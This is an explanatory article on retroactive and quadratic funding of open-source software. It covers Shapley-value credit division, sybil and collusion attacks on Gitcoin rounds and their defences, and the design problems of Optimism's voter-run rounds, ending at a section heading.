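# Automated retroactive funding of open-source software and research by AI

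## What retroactive funding is and what an automated evaluator must do

Retroactive funding pays for work after people can see what it achieved. For example, a programmer publishes a free software library, other programmers come to rely on it, and a funder then sends money in proportion to the library's impact, meaning the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Some funders now use AI models to help estimate that impact and decide how to divide the money.

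Most practical experience with retroactive funding comes from Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers keep in common. Ethereum runs programs as well as recording payments, and it depends heavily on open-source code. Gitcoin is a platform that raises money for such code, best known for quadratic funding, a rule that divides a shared pool so that many small donors count for more than one large donor. Optimism is a network built on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. It has run retroactive rounds since 2021 and, according to Gitcoin's *Retroactive Funding*, has reserved 850 million of its OP tokens, a fifth of the supply, for public goods. Ethereum's funding programmes, including Gitcoin, Optimism and Octant, have distributed "over $150m", according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*. That total includes funding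 that was not retroactive.

### Why useful work goes unpaid

Open-source code and published research are public goods because many people can use them without paying, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that these two properties lead private firms to invest too little in producing knowledge. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) base their guide for policymakers, *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, on that result and add that innovators capture only a fraction of the value they create.

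Open-source developers seem to capture a tiny fraction of the value their software creates. Willison (2025) quotes an estimate by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou of Harvard Business School that widely used open-source software has a supply-side value of $4.15 billion, roughly the cost of rewriting the code once. Its demand-side value is $8.8 trillion, roughly the cost if every firm that uses the code had to write its own copy. Firms wouldn't do that, so $8.8 trillion is a poor guide to what anyone owes the maintainers, but even 1% of it is about twenty times the supply-side value. The firms that depend on a library could share the cost of funding it, but each does better by letting the others pay. Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025* presents retroactive rewards as a correction of this kind of market failure.

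### Who bears the risk

Suppose a developer needs six months to write a security library. A funder offering a grant reads a proposal and pays for the attempt, so if the library fails, the funder loses the money but the developer has still earned a salary. With a prize, the funder announces a target and pays whoever reaches it. The developer then bears the risk of failure and has a strong reason to succeed, but the funder must be able to specify the target. Clancy and colleagues give AI safety as a case where this is hard, because a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one.

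Retroactive funding, like a prize, pays after the work is done, but it sets no target in advance. The funder can therefore reward a library that nobody thought to ask for. The developer takes on a second risk, however, because nobody has promised what the finished work will be worth. Economists call a version of this the hold-up problem. Clancy and colleagues explain that if a prize's terms are vague, the funder can claim that the work fell short and keep the money, and innovators who expect this put in less effort. With no target at all, the problem is presumably worse. The developer has to believe, six months before any judgment, that the eventual judge will be competent and honest. An unpredictable evaluator therefore weakens the incentive to do the work even before it has paid anyone.

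Late payment can also keep people from taking part. Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding*, notes that a well-resourced team can manage six months of unpaid work, but that for an independent contributor it is a barrier to entry. According to Clancy and colleagues' analysis, late payment can even lower the overall chance of success if the people it shuts out had the best ideas. Optimism's *How Retro Funding Works* suggests that investors could pay for the work now in the hope of a share of the later reward. But investors will only do this if they too can predict what the evaluator will reward.

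Retroactive funding can reward developers but cannot penalise them, as dwddao and colleagues point out. A developer whose risky project does harm gets nothing, the same as one whose project failed harmlessly.

### The founding claim

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, set out the case for the mechanism with Optimism in 2021. OSO's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* quotes the core of it: "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful." (OSO is Open Source Observer, a group that measures open-source projects and supplies data for Optimism's rounds.)

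Judging what a project has achieved is very plausibly easier than predicting what it will achieve. An evaluator looking back can read the code, count the users and check whether other researchers built on the result, while a grant committee has only a proposal and must guess. But Owocki, who co-founded Gitcoin and is enthusiastic about retroactive funding, points out that judging the past can be easier than predicting the future and still be hard.

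Retroactive funding is hard because dividing a budget between useful projects requires someone to judge how useful each one was. OSO concluded from Optimism's early rounds that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable but bad at saying by how much. Dwddao and colleagues add that, even in hindsight, it is hard to work out what caused what and to compare projects of very different types. After two years, OSO also conceded that it did not yet have data showing that retroactive funding produces better outcomes than the alternatives. OSO has worked on Optimism's rounds since the second one and would have had good reason to report such data.

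Agreement is also a different thing from accuracy. A panel may agree about a project because everyone on the panel has heard of it.

### Five steps in any round

Optimism divides its process into scoping, scoring and settlement. AI's role is easier to see if we divide the process into five questions: who is eligible, what evidence the organisers gather, who judges, how the organisers combine the judgments, and how they pay.

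The funder first decides what the money is for and writes eligibility rules, such as a requirement that the code be public. A language model can then check applications against those rules, flag duplicates, and search for deserving projects that never applied. It can decide what the money is for only if the funder delegates that choice too.

The evaluator then needs evidence. OSO's *Reward impact with Retro Funding* describes a process in which projects submit an impact statement with links to their work, and OSO verifies the data and turns it into metrics for comparing applicants. Ordinary software does the counting, and a language model can also read documentation, bug reports, research papers, and other material that download counts miss. Some claims are impossible for any outside evaluator to check. One reply on Optimism's forum listed contributions to private chat groups, anything behind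 a login, and most website traffic figures.

The judges may be donors, experts, token holders or an AI model. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes Deep Funding, a scheme conceived by Buterin in which AI models propose how much credit each project owes to the projects it relies on, and a human jury spot-checks the answers. A model has no personal ties to the applicants, which is one reason to use it. Interests distort judgments of past work. For example, dwddao and colleagues cite a finding that tobacco research is 90 times more likely to find no harm when tobacco companies pay for it. But the people who build, choose or instruct the model can also have interests of their own.

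The method used to combine judgments can change a project's score. Suppose three judges give a library 10, 10 and 100 points. The mean is 40 and the median is 10. The median is safer if the third judge is a friend of the library's author, but it discards the best information if that judge is the only one who understands the code. AI can help by predicting the judgments that nobody had time to make, or by giving more weight to judges with a good record.

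Last, somebody sends the money, either in one payment or as a stream over months. Software can do this without human approval. Gitcoin's *AI & Autonomous Funding* describes a range from AI that provides information to people who make the final decision to models that make binding decisions with minimal oversight. A term like "AI-allocated funding" can refer to either end of this range. The difference matters most when the money is sent, because a blockchain payment is hard to reverse.

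### Why credit is hard to divide

Suppose an app is worth 100 and needs two libraries, A and B. The app does not run if either library is removed, so each has a "value if removed" of 100%. The shares add up to 200%, so a funder with 100 to give cannot pay both in full.

Halving both shares would work here, but not in every case. If the app can run on either library, removing just one changes nothing, so each library's value if removed is 0%, and scaling that up still gives 0%. Sempere (2019) makes the same point in *Shapley values* with Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had been missing, the world would still have had calculus, so neither gets any credit.

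The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, handles both cases. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time. Write down how much each adds on joining, do this for every possible order, and take the average. With two necessary libraries:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 100 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

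For *n* contributors, the share of contributor *i* is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders of joining, P is the set of contributors who joined before *i*, and v(P) is the value that P achieves without anyone else. No other rule meets four conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and a contributor's shares in two separate ventures simply add together.

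The choice of rule can change which projects people fund. In one of Sempere's examples, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate project worth 10. Under value if removed, each donor gets credit for 15 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both choose the joint project, producing 15 units instead of 20. Under the Shapley value, each gets 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they fund the separate projects.

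The Shapley value has weaknesses that matter for funding, and the main one is that the answer depends on who counts as a contributor. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders, together with a government's clinics, get 500,000 more people vaccinated. The charity earns credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one party, but for about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. In the app example, library A's maintainers could split it into two packages that the app needs equally. Each of the three necessary contributors would then get a third, so the maintainers would raise their share from a half to two thirds without writing anything new. The Shapley value also ignores who came first, so a late clone that works as well as the original earns half the credit.

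Computing it exactly is #P-hard, which means it is a counting problem with no known fast method, but *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) reports that estimates from random samples work quite well. Sampling doesn't supply the missing data, though. Thirty libraries can form more than a billion combinations, and perhaps only the combination of all thirty has ever existed, so a human or automated evaluator has to guess what the others would have been worth. According to *Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment*, Deep Funding's models instead assign each of a project's direct dependencies a percentage of the credit for that project.

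The Shapley value is probably best used as a yardstick. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) uses it this way to divide a budget among proposals. Paying everyone their exact Shapley value is often impossible, so the aim is to get as close as the budget allows. Using the Shapley value as the yardstick is still a choice, because, as *Shapley values an introductory example* cautions, there is no mathematically "correct" way to assign credit.

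### Five tests of fairness

If no split of the funds is correct in itself, an AI's split can be judged only against a standard that somebody has chosen. An evaluator can match that standard on average and still treat particular applicants badly. Fairness here means passing five tests.

1. Agreement with a stated standard. The funder says in advance what it wants to reward and whose judgment, or which measurement, settles the matter. The evaluator's results should match that standard on cases it has not seen. A high score is worth no more than the standard behind it.

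2. Consistency. The same evidence should produce the same result on a second run, with the applicants in a different order, or with the question in other words. The judgments should also fit together: if A is worth twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, then A should come out at six times C.

3. Equal pay for equal impact, whatever the fame or form of the work. Optimism Foundation's *RetroPGF* instructs voters to count past outcomes only, and to ignore hours worked, team size and future promise. It also subtracts what a project has already received from the network and its members, so two projects with equal impact can fairly get different cheques if one of them has already had a grant.

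4. Resistance to manipulation. Effort that goes into looking valuable, and not into being valuable, should not raise the payment. Splitting a library in two is one such trick; a sybil attack, in which one person poses as many, is another.

5. A way to contest a decision. An applicant should be able to see the grounds for a result, point to an error, and reach somebody with the power to change the payment.

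The third test is the hardest to check from outside. In the second retroactive round of Filecoin, a data-storage network that copied Optimism's approach, 92% of the money went to returning applicants. Owocki treats this as a sign of bias toward familiar names, but the returning applicants could also have received that share because they did most of the useful work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent measure of impact.

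The tests can also conflict. An applicant who can read the exact formula can find a mistake in it and appeal, but can also work out which numbers to inflate before the next round.

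## Quadratic funding at Gitcoin and attacks with false identities

In quadratic funding, donors act as the judges. Each gives a small sum to the projects they like, and a formula uses those gifts to divide a much larger matching pool. The formula fits on one line, so applicants can check their own results and also work out how to inflate them. Donors can fund either finished or proposed work, so the method is retroactive only if they choose to reward finished work.

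### The rule

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here cᵢ is the gift from donor *i* and F is the total that the project receives. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100. Donors give $100 in both cases, but the project with broad support gets a subsidy of $9,900 and the other gets none.

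The rule is meant to cancel free riding, in which each firm lets the others pay. With ordinary donations, a firm stops giving once one more dollar for a library is worth only a dollar to that firm. Under quadratic funding, an extra dollar from donor *i* raises the project's funding at a rate of S/√cᵢ dollars, where S is the sum of all the square roots. For one of the 100 donors above, that rate is 100 to 1. A selfish donor keeps giving until the benefit of this increase equals its cost:

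Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1, so Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S

Vᵢ′(F) is what one more dollar of funding is worth to donor *i*. The right-hand side adds up to 1 across all donors, so one more dollar of funding is worth one dollar to all the donors together. This is the point where spending more would stop creating net value.

The proof needs several assumptions. Organisers must be able to verify that each donor is a different person. Donors must care only about their own benefit, and must adjust their gifts in response to each other until nobody wants to change theirs. Each extra dollar a project receives must add less value than the one before, and the value of one project must not depend on whether another gets funded. Software often breaks this last condition, since an app may need two libraries to run. Somebody must also pay the whole subsidy, and donors must ignore its cost.

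### Sharing a fixed pool

No funder has unlimited money, so Buterin and colleagues also give a version for a fixed budget:

F = α(√c₁ + … + √cₙ)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + … + cₙ)

The organisers lower α until the total fits the budget. Gitcoin reaches the same result by another route, which Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe. It works out each project's subsidy under the full rule, then shrinks all the subsidies by the same factor until they add up to the pool. Suppose three projects each collect $100 and share a pool of $1,020:

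| Project | Donations | Subsidy before scaling | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 gifts of $1 | $9,900 | $990 |
| B | 4 gifts of $25 | $300 | $30 |
| C | 1 gift of $100 | $0 | $0 |

With a fixed pool, one project can gain only if others lose. Most Gitcoin rounds therefore also cap the share any one project can take and pass the excess to the other projects.

### One donor posing as many

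Suppose a donor splits *c* dollars equally over *k* accounts. The project then receives

F = (k × √(c/k))² = k² × c/k = kc

The donor has paid *c*, so the subsidy before scaling is (k − 1)c. It is zero with one account and grows with every account the donor adds.

In the example above, suppose the donor to project C secretly owns C and splits the $100 into twenty gifts of $5. C's subsidy before scaling rises from $0 to $1,900. The pool now pays about $835 to A, $25 to B and $160 to C. The owner gets the original $100 back and gains $160, nearly all of which would otherwise have gone to A.

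Buterin and colleagues recognised this problem from the start and wrote that without control over fraud the system "simply cannot get off the ground", but they may have understated it. In their example, α is 0.1 and one person gives *x* dollars from each of 20 identities. They calculate that the project receives 40x for an outlay of 20x, and that the fraud is profitable only with more than 1/α identities (here ten). This calculation omits the second half of their fixed-budget formula. When it is included, the project receives 58x, and two identities are enough to make a profit.

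Quadratic voting has the same weakness, since it counts the square root of the tokens each voter commits. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed votes from five blockchain organisations and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to match the honest voters. Splitting tokens over many wallets cut the cost more than 1,000-fold in all five. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker spending $74,900 could have matched the entire honest vote by using many wallets, but only 0.38% of that vote with a single wallet. The calculation assumes that no more honest voters would turn out to stop a visible attack, so the true cost could be higher.

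### Collusion among real people

Even when identity checks stop people from posing as several donors, real donors can still collude. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, considers two project owners who each have *c* dollars to spend. If each gives everything to their own project, each gets the money back. If each gives half to their own project and half to the other's, each project receives (2√(c/2))² = 2c before scaling, so both owners double their money. The same trade works in quadratic voting. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) finds that two voters who back each other's projects each multiply their voting power by √2.

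Such deals are fragile because each partner gains by cheating. An owner who accepts the other's *c*/2 and then puts all of *c* into their own project receives about 2.9*c*. Buterin and colleagues show that members of a large cartel also gain by cheating. With α at 0.1, 100 members who each donate $1,000 would collect $1 million and make $9,000 each. A member who donates nothing but still takes an equal share would make $801 more.

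I'd put limited weight on this defence when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Projects can enter every Gitcoin round, as Pasquini points out, so a partner who gets cheated can refuse the next deal. Donations on a public blockchain are also visible, which makes cheating easy to spot.

Donors can have the same effect as a cartel without making a deal. Miller and colleagues prove that if donors care about one another as well as themselves, quadratic funding gives a project more than the optimal amount. In their example, one project benefits two people and another benefits one person with many friends. The friends donate out of kindness, and as their number grows, the second project eventually receives the whole pool.

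Something similar seems to have happened at Gitcoin. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who ran rounds there, and six complained that the rule favoured the most popular projects. One said donors have no time to read every description, so they give to the names they remember. But the same volunteer thought popularity fades if a project doesn't deliver, and had seen loudly promoted projects fall away after a round or two. Owocki seems to agree with the complaint. In *Transition Stewards Meetings*, a running record of Gitcoin's 2026 strategy talks, he wrote that "qf's known failure mode is rewarding whoever already has an audience".

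### Checking that donors are people

Gitcoin's main defence against false accounts is Passport, a service that scores how likely it is that a real and distinct person controls a wallet. Users collect "stamps" as evidence. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) describes how users link social media accounts and can raise their score by staking tokens (locking them up as a deposit). Passport also offers a model score, which a machine-learning model calculates from a wallet's past transactions.

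GG24, Gitcoin's round of October 2025, accepted either kind of evidence. According to Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), a donor needed a model score above 50 or more than 15 stamps, and only donations above $1 counted towards matching. (Giveth is the donation platform that ran the quadratic funding for GG24.)

The check takes honest donors' time and requires them to give up some privacy. A real person with a new wallet and few linked accounts can fail it, which can reduce a project's matching funds. The co-founder of one project, Recon, complained that it ranked fifth by money donated and thirteenth by number of donors, but only 28th by matching funds. Giveth replied that just nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, were eligible for matching. It didn't say how many of the others came from suspicious accounts and how many came from people who had never completed the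 check.

Recon's co-founder got an explanation during a five-day review period before the money went out. That partly meets the fifth test of fairness, a way to contest a decision, although the payout didn't change.

### Discounting pairs who give alike

If we expand the square in the quadratic formula, the subsidy turns out to be a sum over pairs of donors, in which each pair adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ). Buterin proposed in 2019 to shrink the contribution of pairs who keep supporting the same projects. This is pairwise-bounded matching, and it multiplies each pair's contribution by

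dᵢⱼ = M / (M + Oᵢⱼ)

where Oᵢⱼ is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over every project that both donors support, and M is a constant that the organisers choose. Suppose M is $25. Two donors with an overlap of $1 keep 96% of their subsidy, while two with an overlap of $75 keep only 25%. However much a pair gives, it can never draw more than 2M, or $50, before scaling.

This method works well against a few rich friends, but much less well against a large group of small accounts. An attacker who splits $100 evenly over 20 accounts and gives it all to one project keeps 83% of the subsidy. With 100 accounts, the same $100 keeps 96% of a much larger subsidy. The method also penalizes honest donors, because two strangers who independently value the same ten libraries look just like colluders. Dwddao and colleagues report that it reduced "dominance" by 20–30%, but they don't define the term or name the rounds.

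### Cluster matching

Connection-oriented cluster matching rewards projects for support from different groups of donors. It grew out of work on collusion by Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*. The version that Miller and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Treat each project's donors as a group. A donor who supports several projects belongs to several groups, with a weight in each equal to the share of their giving that went to that project.
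2. To calculate the subsidy for one project, take two groups, *g* and *h*. Add up the weighted donations to the project from people who are in *g* but not *h*, then do the same for people in *h* but not *g*.
3. Multiply the two sums and take the square root. Repeat for every pair of groups and add up the results.
4. Scale all the subsidies to fit the pool.

In symbols, with w for a donor's weight in a group, the subsidy before scaling is

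Σ over all g and h of √[(Σ cᵢwᵢg for i in g but not h) × (Σ cⱼwⱼh for j in h but not g)]

Suppose Ana and Ben each give $10 to a library. Ana also gives $10 to project X, and Ben gives $10 to project Y. Each donor has a weight of one half in each of their groups, so the pair of groups X and Y adds √(5 × 5) = $5 to the library's match. The formula counts each pair in both orders, which makes $10. Plain quadratic funding would give the library a $20 match.

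If Ana and Ben had given only to the library, the subsidy would be zero. Everyone who donates to the library belongs to the library's own group, so there is no donor outside that group to pair them with. The subsidy would also be zero if both had given to the library and project X. One round manager objected to this, saying that people who reach the same conclusion independently "start getting penalized". Four of Recon's nine eligible donations came from people who gave to nothing else, so under this formula those four donations would have added nothing to its match.

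Gitcoin had earlier tried grouping donors by the exact set of projects they supported, but an attacker could make each false account look unique by adding tiny gifts to different projects. The weights make this tactic much less effective. Twenty false accounts that each give $5 to the attacker's project and 5 cents to a different second project would generate about $19 in total matching funds, compared with $1,900 under plain quadratic funding. To raise that total to $950, each account would have to give a full $5 to its second project. The attacker would then have given $100 to other people's projects, unless they owned those projects too.

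Round managers quickly adopted cluster matching, using it alone or blended with plain quadratic funding in 32 of 38 Gitcoin rounds between late 2023 and the 2025 study. Those 32 rounds gave out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight interviewees thought cluster matching divided money better than plain quadratic funding, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a donation no longer guarantees any match.

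These findings concern satisfaction, and Miller and colleagues didn't check whether the money reached more useful projects. One of them worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the method. They also ran simulations with 25 donors in five groups, and cluster matching came closer to the best level of funding than the plain rule at every level of mutual concern they tried. But the simulations had a single project and no limit on the subsidy, so they don't show how well the method divides a fixed pool among competing projects.

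### Encrypted votes

MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) counters bribery by preventing voters from proving how they voted. A voter registers a digital key and encrypts each vote so that only the round's coordinator can read it. The voter can later send another encrypted message that replaces the key, after which votes signed with the old key don't count. Someone who buys a vote can watch the voter cast it but can't tell whether it counts. The coordinator then publishes the totals with a cryptographic proof that they are correct, without revealing individual votes.

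The coordinator can still read every vote, so voters must trust that person to keep the votes secret. Voting with MACI also takes more steps, and dwddao and colleagues say that usability problems have limited it to mid-sized settings. MACI on its own does not stop false accounts, because a person who controls twenty accounts does not need to bribe anyone.

GG24 used MACI for its privacy projects. Gitcoin counted 7,427 votes across 93 projects. Gitcoin's case study credits MACI with "successfully preventing vote-buying and bribery", but gives no measurement to support this. Such a measurement would be hard to get because people buy votes in private.

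### From $38,000 to GG24

Gitcoin's first round, in 2019, had a matching pool of $25,000, to which about 200 donors added $13,000. Small donors and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, paid for the first six rounds, and then cryptocurrency companies joined. These details come from Owocki's *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a history he drafted with the AI model Claude and called a best effort. By the fifteenth round, the total had reached $4.4 million, according to dwddao and colleagues.

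Gitcoin's simplest defence, a cap on funding per project, may have moved the most money. In its twelfth round, Gitcoin capped each project at 2.5% of a $1 million pool. Ten of 758 projects hit the cap, and Owocki estimates that this moved $414,000, about 41% of the pool, to the other 748. The estimate is preliminary and dates from before Gitcoin removed suspected fraud.

Gitcoin's software business did less well. In May 2025 Gitcoin closed Grants Stack, its software for running funding rounds, because the organisation was earning only about $1 million a year and spending far more. GG24 followed in October, with outside teams running most of the work and a total of about $1.8 million in six domains:

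| Domain | Budget | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools and infrastructure | $600,000 | Deep Funding ($350,000), quadratic funding ($200,000) |
| Targeted development and adoption | $450,000 | Conviction voting, retroactive funding |
| Public goods research and development | $332,500 | Conviction voting, retroactive funding |
| Privacy | $150,000 | Quadratic voting with MACI |
| Interoperability and analytics | $150,000 | Quadratic funding ($100,000) |
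| Information finance | $125,000 | Conditional funding markets |

In conviction voting, support for a project grows the longer a voter keeps their tokens committed to it. The budgets given here are those at launch. Owocki notes that between $125,500 and $170,680 of the money requested from Gitcoin was for running the rounds.

Quadratic funding, once Gitcoin's only method, now divided just $300,000. Gitcoin reports that 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 78 projects in the two quadratic rounds, down from $95,278 in the previous round, GG23. Much of that fall probably reflects there being fewer projects, since GG23 had 235. The average amount donated per project rose from about $405 to $470. Reviews of the round still concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure.

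Giveth also searched the GG24 data by hand for false donors who had passed the Passport check. It found that excluding them had "no practical influence" after cluster matching, so it didn't change the results. Cluster matching may have removed their influence, or there may have been too few of them to affect the results. Giveth didn't publish a count, so its results don't show what share of donors were false.

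The cap had a much clearer effect. In the developer tools round, ten projects reached the limit of $10,000 each, which used up half the pool. They included Human Passport (the new name of the service that checked the donors), which had 604 donors, and DeVouch, which had 29.

### What became of GG25

GG25 doesn't seem to have taken place. In late 2025 Gitcoin announced it as the pilot for a new strategy of finding projects to invest in. Gitcoin then scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, with a single domain and about 70% of the money from outside partners. The domain was likely to be defensive accelerationism (d/acc), the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people.

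Gitcoin then changed its plans twice. In June 2026 it proposed using its funding tools to help society through the AI transition, and by July it was moving its funding from open-source software towards local public goods. It has since named the new project Techne. On 30 November 2026, the open-discussion section of Gitcoin's forum listed several threads about Techne and none with GG25 in the title. This is weak evidence about GG25's status, since threads about it could be in another section. By Gitcoin's count, its matching pool still held $10.2 million in July.

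### AI-run donors

AI agents could make false donors cheaper by running them. An agent can keep a social media account active, give a wallet a believable history, and spread donations so that no two accounts look alike. How much this helps an attacker depends on the cost of each account.

Suppose an attacker who owns a project runs *k* accounts, each of which costs *f* to set up and donates *x*. With the fixed-budget formula, the profit is

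k × [α(k − 1)x − f]

If α is 0.1, each account donates $1 and setting one up costs $5, the attack is profitable with more than 51 accounts. If AI cuts the setup cost to 50 cents, it is profitable with more than six. In a real round, α falls as false donations increase, so the attacker would need somewhat more accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* reaches a similar conclusion for quadratic voting, where a cost per account, f, makes the attack more expensive but doesn't stop it. The attacker's votes per dollar level off at 1/(2√f), so making accounts 100 times cheaper gives the attacker ten times as many votes per dollar.

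AI can't reduce all of an attacker's costs. Earning some Passport stamps still requires locking up tokens, and cluster matching still forces false donors to give real money to other projects. These defences should therefore work better against AI than checks that an account looks human. But the reward for beating them is large. GG24's quadratic rounds paid out an average of $233 in matching funds per donor, while the average donation was about $12.

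GG24 offers little evidence on whether machine-learning detectors are keeping up with attackers. Passport's checks let through some accounts that Giveth's analysts considered false, but Giveth did not report how many there were, whether AI ran any of them, or how many real people failed the check. That last number could be high even with a good detector. Suppose 1,000 real people and 100 false accounts try to donate, and the detector catches 90% of the false accounts but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It would reject 90 false accounts and 50 real people, so more than a third of its rejections would be mistakes. At GG24's average per donor, those 50 people would have directed about $11,650 in matching funds.

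## Optimism's rounds decided by human voters

Optimism avoided most of the trouble with false accounts by choosing who could vote. Its voters, called badgeholders, judged what projects had already achieved, so the rounds put Buterin's founding claim to a fairly direct test. Badgeholders divided money between projects in five rounds from 2021 to 2024. (In Round 4 they chose between metrics instead, the start of Optimism's move to formulas.)

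| Round | Voters | Projects | Rule | Paid out | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | 22 | 58 of 76 paid | Quadratic | $1 million | Payments varied little |
| 2 (early 2023) | 69 | All 195 paid | Mean | 10 million OP | Applications were too vague to judge |
| 3 (late 2023) | 145 | 501 of 643 paid | Median, with a quorum of 17 votes | 30 million OP | Overloaded voters, campaigning applicants |
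| 5 (autumn 2024) | 111 | 79 paid | Median within each category | 8 million OP | Flattest payments of any round |
| 6 (late 2024) | 138 | About 88 entered | Round 5 format | 2.4 million OP | Voters disagreed about the best projects |

### Small panels and vague evidence

In Round 1, the median funded project received $14,670 and the top tenth received more than $36,919, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1*. The cutoff for the top tenth was therefore only about 2.5 times the median. Optimism selected 24 badgeholders to vote, and *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) reports that 22 took part.

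In Round 2, each project received the mean of the shares that voters gave it. With 69 voters dividing 10 million OP, each voter controlled about 145,000 OP. A voter who gave a project 1% of their votes sent it about 1,450 OP, even if no one else voted for it. All 195 projects received something, although the median voter backed only 30.

Voters had little information for judging applicants. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) found that applicants tended to describe their hopes for the future instead of their results, and listed their funding sources without amounts. Many recipients were also surprised to get money, so the prospect of a reward is unlikely to have encouraged their work.

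Optimism also tried to pay individual contributors to EIP-4844, an upgrade to Ethereum, using a list that gave each person a weight. Ethereum developers objected that this would draw people towards visible work. The list left out people who deserved to be included, even though Optimism's own engineers had helped build the upgrade.

### A quorum and 643 projects

Round 3 had more than three times as many projects on the ballot. *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box*, by OSO co-founder Carl Cervone (2024), analysed the round's 21,813 votes and found that the average badgeholder voted on about 200 projects. *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024) reports a survey in which the median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the round. That leaves less than five minutes for each of 200 projects, even for someone who did nothing else in those hours.

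Badgeholders could publish lists of suggested votes for others to copy. This should have let specialists share what they knew, but most of the 20 most popular lists gave no clear reasons, and a few badgeholders used theirs to promote their own projects.

To get paid, a project needed votes from at least 17 badgeholders and a median vote above 1,500 OP, and 142 projects fell short. Badgeholders chose which applications to read and tended to pick projects they already knew and liked, so an obscure project could miss the quorum even if no one had judged it poor. Applicants responded by campaigning. In a small, unrepresentative poll, badgeholders reported receiving an average of more than 15 direct messages from applicants, and several complained of a popularity contest.

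Once a project had the 17 votes it needed for quorum, further votes could hurt it. The median covered only the badgeholders who entered a number for that project, so lukewarm votes pulled it down. Modular Crypto received 50 votes, 18 of them above 25,000 OP, but 31 small votes and a zero gave it a low median. Aestus Relay received only 22 votes but had a high median. One badgeholder pointed out that a project certain to reach quorum should promote itself only to voters who already love it.

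A zero vote could do even more damage. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* gives an extreme example: four voters give a project 0 and four give it 100, so the mean and median are both 50. One more zero lowers the mean to 44.4 and the median to 0. Similarly, a sixth zero cut the median for Immunefi, a security platform, from 165,000 to 130,000 OP. On average, a zero cost a project about 2,000 OP.

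The fifth of projects that brought Optimism the most fee revenue received only 5% of the rewards. Cuesta Cañada treats this as a failure to reward the projects that drive Optimism's growth. Fees are a poor measure of impact for some projects, though, since a programming language can be essential to every app on the network and generate no fees itself. Stronger evidence of a problem comes from the voters themselves. According to OSO, most badgeholders thought projects running on the network had received too little.

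### How the median flattens payments

Suppose 25 voters judge a large project. Nine know it well and each give it 15% of the money, and the other sixteen each give it 2%. The mean is 6.7%, but the median is 2%. A small project that all 25 voters give 2% also has a median of 2%, so the two projects earn the same, even though more than a third of the voters think the large one is worth over seven times as much.

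The median flattens payments when strong support for a project comes from a minority of voters, which is likely when only a minority understands the work. If a majority, 13 of the 25 voters, gave the large project 15%, its median would rise to 15%.

Voters' habits make this worse. In a forum reply, OSO's Cervone explained that many badgeholders want to give something to everyone who had any impact, and hesitate to give more than 10% to anyone. Working from memory, Cervone put the typical median at 1–2% for a small project and 3–5% for a large one. A large team can exploit this by splitting its work:

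- One entry at 3–5% earns 3–5% of the money.
- Five entries at 1–2% each earn 5–10%.

In Round 3, small applicants had already received more per person than large ones. Protocol Guild, a group of more than 100 Ethereum developers who share their funding, received the largest payment, but it came to only about 6,000 OP per person, while the 112 people who applied as individuals averaged about 15,000 OP.

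Several teams split their work into multiple entries in Round 5. Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* reports that Upnode received 285,000 OP for three entries and libp2p received 384,000 OP for four. Per entry, both teams averaged close to the median project's 93,000 OP. Upnode and Hildr had each received 62,000 OP in Round 3, but in Round 5 Hildr's single entry earned 94,000 OP, about a third of Upnode's total. Upnode's three entries may have covered more work, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. But even the lowest-ranked project received 37,000 OP, so seven entries of that quality would have earned more than the 235,000 OP that go-ethereum, the top project, received.

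Cervone also points out that go-ethereum, Protocol Guild and Solidity all received less OP than in Round 3. But the pool had shrunk from 30 million to 8 million OP, and all three received a larger share of it, so the drop is weaker evidence of bias against large projects than it looks.

### Testing experts against other voters

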